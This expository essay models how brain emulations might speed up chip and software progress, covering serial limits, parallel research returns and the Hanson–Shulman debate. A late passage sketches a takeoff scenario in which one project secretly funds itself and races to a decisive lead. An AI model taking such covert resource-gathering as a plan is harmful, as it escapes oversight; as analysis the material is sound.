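In Yudkowsky's loop, engineers who run on the chips they design reach infinite speed at a finite date, because every doubling of the chips' capacity doubles their speed of thought. If chips gain only parallel capacity, the steps that each emulation must run in sequence eventually limit its speed. Yudkowsky's equation covers this case because it works with any curve for computer progress. In the comments under his 2008 post, he told Hanson that such a loop can stall for a very long time if the curve is flat or bounded.

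### A fixed team with a speed limit

The illustrative emulation from the running-time formula has a serial floor of 0.011 seconds per second of brain time. Suppose a team of such engineers starts in real time, never grows, and doubles the capacity of its chips after every eighteen subjective months of work. Each engineer gets an equal share of the new capacity. After y subjective months, the next subjective month takes

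dt/dy = 0.989 · 2^(−y/18) + 0.011

calendar months. The first term is the parallel work, which halves with every doubling of capacity, and the second is the floor. Integrating from the start gives the calendar months elapsed:

t = 25.7 · (1 − 2^(−y/18)) + 0.011y

The formula's second term grows without limit as y increases, so infinite thinking would take infinite calendar time. With only the first term, t would stay below 25.7 however large y became, and the engineers could fit unlimited thinking into about two years.

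| Doublings of capacity | Speed factor | Calendar months elapsed | Calendar months with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| 6 | 38 | 26.5 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 84 | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 91 | 29.6 | 26.0 |
| 40 | 91 | 33.6 | 26.0 |

The speed factor levels off near 91. From then on, eighteen subjective months take 18 × 0.011 = 0.198 calendar months, so capacity doubles about every six days. This is ordinary exponential growth, with about sixty doublings a year, or a factor of 10¹⁸. Limits on manufacturing or physics would surely stop the loop well before the year ended.

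An outside observer would hardly notice the floor in the first two years. Ten doublings would take the emulated team 27.6 months with the floor and 25.9 without it, compared with fifteen years for living engineers. A lower ceiling would matter more, because the long-run doubling time is eighteen months divided by the highest speed factor. A ceiling of 20 gives one doubling every 27 days, and a ceiling of 2 gives one every nine months.

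Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to give researchers chips from six doublings ahead. This would raise this team's speed factor from 1 to 38 at the start, but only from 84 to 91, or about 9%, after ten doublings. So the feedback is strong at first and then nearly vanishes, although progress stays fast. Hanson had pointed out in the same comments that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and a team of engineers that faster chips barely speed up is a good example.

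A team that starts with a large hardware overhang would skip the accelerating phase. From the first day, its chips would improve dozens of times faster than today's, but the pace would hardly increase after that.

### More engineers at the same speed

Suppose instead that every engineer stays at a speed factor of 1 and all new capacity goes to copies. Progress then depends on how much faster a larger team works. A common assumption is that research output grows as the number of researchers to some power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles its output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the team raises output by 41%, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

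Let y now stand for *effective research time*, where one month is what the original team achieves in a month. Capacity still doubles after every eighteen months of y, and the number of engineers doubles with it. In Yudkowsky's units, the equation becomes

dy/dt = e^(λy)

With y in months, this is dy/dt = 2^(λy/18), and y becomes infinite after 18/(λ ln 2) months, or about 26/λ.

| λ | Output when the team doubles | First doubling (months) | Ten doublings (months) | Infinite capacity (months) |
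|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.00 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 26 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 15.2 | 50.3 | 52 |
| 0.25 | × 1.19 | 16.5 | 85.5 | 104 |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | 17.4 | 130 | 260 |
| 0 | × 1.00 | 18.0 | 180 | never |

The equation again gives a finite date, even though nobody thinks any faster than a living person. This is odd, because Yudkowsky considered extra researchers a poor substitute for faster ones. The difference is that the equation doesn't limit the number of engineers, while a single emulation can use only so many processors. The equation is close to Solomonoff's model, in which cheaper computing enlarged the research community.

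An owner could combine the two. For the illustrative emulation, an extra 1% of speed costs about 2% more processors at a speed factor of 45. If λ is 0.5, spending that 2% on copies also adds 1% to research output. Below 45, speed is the better purchase, and above it copies are. An owner who sped up the original team to 45 and then added copies would reach infinite capacity after about 28 months, only two months later than in Yudkowsky's version. (This ignores the cost of memory, which would favour speed.)

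So the serial floor alone doesn't rule out a runaway loop. The question becomes how many emulations can usefully work on chips at once, rather than how fast they can run.

### What is known about λ

Yudkowsky's equation assumes that chips improve with engineers' subjective years rather than calendar years. A commenter noted at the time that the chip industry also hired many more engineers while chips were improving, and asked how much of Moore's Law this explained. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that Moore's Law held steady because the workforce kept growing, and that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

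Equitable Growth's blog post *Must-Read* calls it odd to describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million to take as few people as the first doubling did. That is a fair objection to treating constant effort per doubling as normal, but the loop depends only on how research effort relates to chip progress.

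Eighteen is about 2^4.2, so the number of researchers needed has doubled roughly once for every six doublings of density. A fixed team at top speed would therefore take longer to achieve each doubling. If λ is 1, the time per doubling would rise from six days to twelve after six more doublings, then to 24 after another six, and growth would no longer be exponential.

The rising number of engineers needed for each doubling matters much less for a team that grows through copying. Each new generation of chips doubles the number of engineers, while the next doubling requires only about 12% more. The finite date moves from about 26/λ months to about 31/λ, or from 52 to 62 months if λ is 0.5.

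This calculation assumes that doubling density halves the price of computing, which hasn't always been true. Computing costs fell slowly from 2010 to 2013, for example. If the price stops falling, denser chips will no longer make more engineers affordable, and the loop will stop.

We also can't infer λ from the historical record. If λ is 1, an 18-fold larger workforce did 18 times as much effective research, so each doubling has become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, that workforce did only 4.2 times as much, so each doubling has become 4.2 times harder. Both accounts fit Bloom and colleagues' figures equally well, but the finite date is about 31 months in the first and 62 months in the second.

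Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubts that λ can stay constant. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) discusses automated researchers in general, but most of its argument applies to emulated ones. A second factory with the same equipment doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that only repeats the first team's discovery adds no new one. Extra researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

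In Trammell's example, engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line could shorten the process by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and argues that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can work productively.

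What happens to the loop depends on how quickly that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the loop runs away as in the standard models.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than research gets harder, the loop still runs away, but later.
- If it only keeps pace with the growing difficulty, chips improve exponentially, perhaps faster than before, but without accelerating.

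For faster researchers to build faster chips ever sooner, the limit on how many researchers the industry can usefully employ would have to double more than once for every six doublings of chip density. The industry has found useful work for 18 times as many researchers, which is about one doubling for every six of density. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, so the limit may have risen faster than that. Nobody had a reason to find out how many researchers the industry could have employed.

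A fixed limit would still allow rapid progress. If a project could use at most a thousand times the original team and λ were 0.5 up to that point, research would go about 32 times faster, and capacity would double every 17 days as long as the doublings didn't get harder.

Emulations copied from one engineer would share that engineer's memories and working habits, so they would need little introduction to a project. Trammell expects automated researchers to bring a large, one-time rise in the number who can work together, for much the same reason. But copies would also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers of artificial neural networks to overcome this by training the networks to differ from one another. Changing a brain is harder, so an emulation project would probably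 have to scan more people.

Trammell says this parameter has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Fixing the period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Until someone runs this experiment, a value such as 0.5 is a convenient guess, and using it for a team a million times larger than any in history is even more doubtful.

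### Factories and experiments

The loop also assumes that only the engineers' thinking speed limits chip progress. Suppose that three of the eighteen months behind each doubling go to building equipment, processing silicon and running physical tests, and that these three months don't shrink. (The three-month figure is invented.) If the engineers think 91 times faster, the other fifteen months shrink to five days, so a doubling takes three months and five days. Chips then improve only 5.7 times faster.

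Amdahl's law applies here too, with physical work as the serial part, so even infinitely fast engineers couldn't exceed six times the old pace. A fixed delay in every generation, however short, also means that neither version of the loop can fit endless generations before a finite date. If every step in Yudkowsky's 36-month series includes a one-month wait, n steps take almost 36 + n months.

Extra engineers could reduce the number of waits by running many experiments side by side and choosing the best result, but not when they need the result of one experiment to design the next. One of Yudkowsky's commenters added that chip factories are so expensive, and so dependent on the rest of the economy, that faster design would help only up to a point.

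Yudkowsky assumed faster robots and instruments, which would shorten the part of the delay caused by slow handling. Some chemical and thermal steps would be harder to speed up, and a new factory would still have to be built before its chips could make anyone faster.

### Fast engineers and slow software

Chip engineers do much of their work through software, which might not speed up even if the engineers did. Yudkowsky guessed that giving living engineers computers from ten years earlier or later would change Intel's eighteen-month doubling time by only about a month.

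The former Intel engineer who disagreed with him, a commenter named Jed, had worked in process engineering (developing the manufacturing steps for new chips) for two years. In his experience, more computing power led to faster progress, and the relationship was probably close to linear. Smaller transistors don't behave like scaled-down copies of larger ones, so engineers depended on simulations to find the best way to shrink a design. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because faster computers handled the extra work.

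When Yudkowsky asked Jed for numbers, he guessed that computers from ten years in the future would let engineers complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He assumed, conservatively, that manufacturing development wouldn't speed up at all, because it needs a lot of physical experiments. Intel would therefore have little use for hundreds of new designs on the same manufacturing process, and would probably try more radical ones instead.

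Jed also said that Intel generally couldn't substitute more processors for faster ones, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once, and such software was much harder to change later than ordinary software. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's Law should then slow down, given that serial speeds had already levelled off.

Jed didn't expect the difficulty of parallel programming to slow chip design. Programmers had learned to get nearly proportional speedups from dozens of processors, and often from hundreds, which he thought would be enough for the next ten years. He expected trouble mainly when engineers needed a fundamentally new kind of simulation, because parallel programs are hard to reorganise. Another commenter found this suspiciously neat. If software had been the bottleneck, parallel programming would have to improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's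 Law on schedule.

Transistor counts kept growing at close to the old rate for years afterwards, although serial speed rose only slowly. Chipmakers' tools were evidently fast enough for engineers who think at ordinary human speed, but emulated engineers would need much faster ones. At a speed factor of 91, an engineer would wait about fifteen subjective minutes for a program that takes ten seconds to compile.

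Cannell considered emulations that run on gigahertz chips and think a million times faster than a brain. For them, a subjective second would last about a thousand clock cycles. A screen that refreshed sixty times per subjective second would have to compute each picture in a few dozen cycles, but he estimated that graphics software needs at least about a million. More processors would help only until each pixel had its own. He concluded that very fast minds would be best at work that needs little computing, such as writing.

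Someone who did scientific computing replied that he spent about 1% of his development time waiting for computers, then soon corrected this to about 10%. Cannell, who worked on video games, estimated his own share at 10% to 30%. If the software runs no faster, this waiting time limits how much the whole job can speed up.

| Share of time spent waiting for software | Gain at a speed factor of 91 | Gain at a speed factor of 1,000,000 |
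|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

At 10%, raising the speed factor from 91 to a million adds almost nothing. So the tools' serial speed matters at least as much as the emulation's serial floor, even though both run on the same chips.

### Can the engineers rewrite their tools?

Hanson expects faster researchers to still build faster chips ever sooner. In *Em Software Results*, he argues that software with a large serial part would seem more and more sluggish to emulated engineers. They would switch to parallel tools and give up automatic checks that can't run in parallel. If parallel software proved too hard to write, software would lose value, and emulations would do more tasks without it.

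Some of the engineers' everyday tools look easy to convert to run in parallel. One of Hanson's readers, who knew how compilers work, wrote that nothing forces compilers for most programming languages to run serially. Cannell and the scientific programmer agreed on a massively parallel compiler as a first project for a very fast mind. At a speed factor of a million, 100,000 subjective years of work on it would take little more than a calendar month. A team limited to a speed factor of 91 could still finish ten subjective years of rewriting in forty days.

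The scientific programmer also proposed splitting a project into a hundred parts, writing the code for all of them, and compiling everything at once. Cannell objected that if a batch took thirty seconds, a mind running a million times faster than a human would experience the wait as about a year and would have forgotten the code by then. At 91 times human speed, the wait would feel like about 45 minutes, which is annoying but bearable. Batching is therefore much more practical at the modest speeds the illustrative emulation can reach.

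Chip simulations are harder to fix. A program that simulates a processor has to work through clock cycles in order, much as a brain simulation works through time steps. Engineers can run thousands of different tests at the same time, but the steps that must run in order set a minimum time for each long test. Trammell makes the same point about experiments in AI research, where more hardware allows more experiments at once but only faster chips shorten each one. Rewriting the software would remove delays caused by poor organisation, but engineers would still have to wait for long chains of steps to finish.

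François-René Rideau, a programmer whose suggestions Hanson published, thought that fast emulations would change how they work to cope with this. They would have plenty of parallel computing power, so they would let computers search through huge numbers of possible programs at once. But a bug that wasted a run would lose them a lot of time, and programming would in some ways resemble the days of punch cards, when people checked their work carefully before handing it in.

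### Improving the emulations instead of the chips

Engineers could also avoid chip factories by making emulation software more efficient, so that existing hardware supports more researchers. Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed in November 2008 about how far this could go.

Hanson described a competitive industry in which dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would seldom be much more than a year ahead. Shortcuts in the software would soon make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper, after which further savings would be hard to find. Companies would start selling emulations once emulations cost less than human wages, and would assign the fastest to important projects such as better chips. The economy would speed up and then settle into a faster rate of growth.

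In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that the leading project would have something better to do than sell its product. As soon as an emulated engineer cost less than a living one, the project could fill its own staff with copies, and only hardware would limit their number. He let s be the researcher-years spent on improving emulations so far, h the hardware available, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

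ds/dt = h · e

where e depends on s, and h stays fixed in the short run. Better software raises e, which provides more researchers, who improve the software further. Shulman thought steady growth would require a very particular relationship between e and s. With ten times the hardware that this called for, he expected an immediate explosion.

Suppose e grows as s to the power a. If a is below 1, research speeds up, but its growth stays slower than exponential. If a is 1, it grows exponentially, and if a is above 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time. The amount of hardware doesn't affect which of these happens, but ten times as much makes everything happen ten times sooner. That could still decide a race, since the project would do a year's research in about five weeks.

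Shulman expected the hardware to be available. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies where thousands of people had worked before. A private company could raise the money by selling music, games and books without revealing who had made them, or through secret deals with a few billionaires.

This loop suits parallel hardware well. It doesn't require emulations to run faster than a brain or factories to produce new chips. But Shulman's equation sets λ to 1, counting every researcher-year equally. If λ is 0.5, a team a thousand times larger works only about 32 times as fast, and Trammell's limit could reduce the gain further.

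The loop also depends on continued software improvements. If Hanson is right that the easy savings run out after several orders of magnitude, the loop would produce a large one-time gain and then stop. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could achieve even that gain without understanding the brain well enough to design an artificial intelligence from scratch.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether one project could keep the gains to itself. Shulman argued that millions of copies of a few carefully chosen people would cooperate far better than any normal organisation, and that a government would seize the technology from a company that tried to sell it. Hanson replied that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and human projects leak information. If Hanson is right, the hardware and the improvements would spread among many competitors, and no single team would get the thousandfold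 increase that Shulman assumes.

In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson still predicts that sometime in the next century the world economy will go, in less than a decade, from its present growth rate to doubling every month or faster. He bases this on earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, after which growth was more than a hundred times faster. A reader on Econlib objected (2008) that those leaps started from almost nothing, so the next one can't be as large in percentage terms, but the industrial economy grew out of a farming economy that was already large. A more serious weakness is that the prediction rests on only a handful of transitions.

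Hanson's forecast doesn't require emulations to keep thinking faster. If an economy can copy its workers as quickly as it can build computers, it could grow very rapidly even if every emulation runs at a fixed speed, provided that factories can also multiply that quickly.
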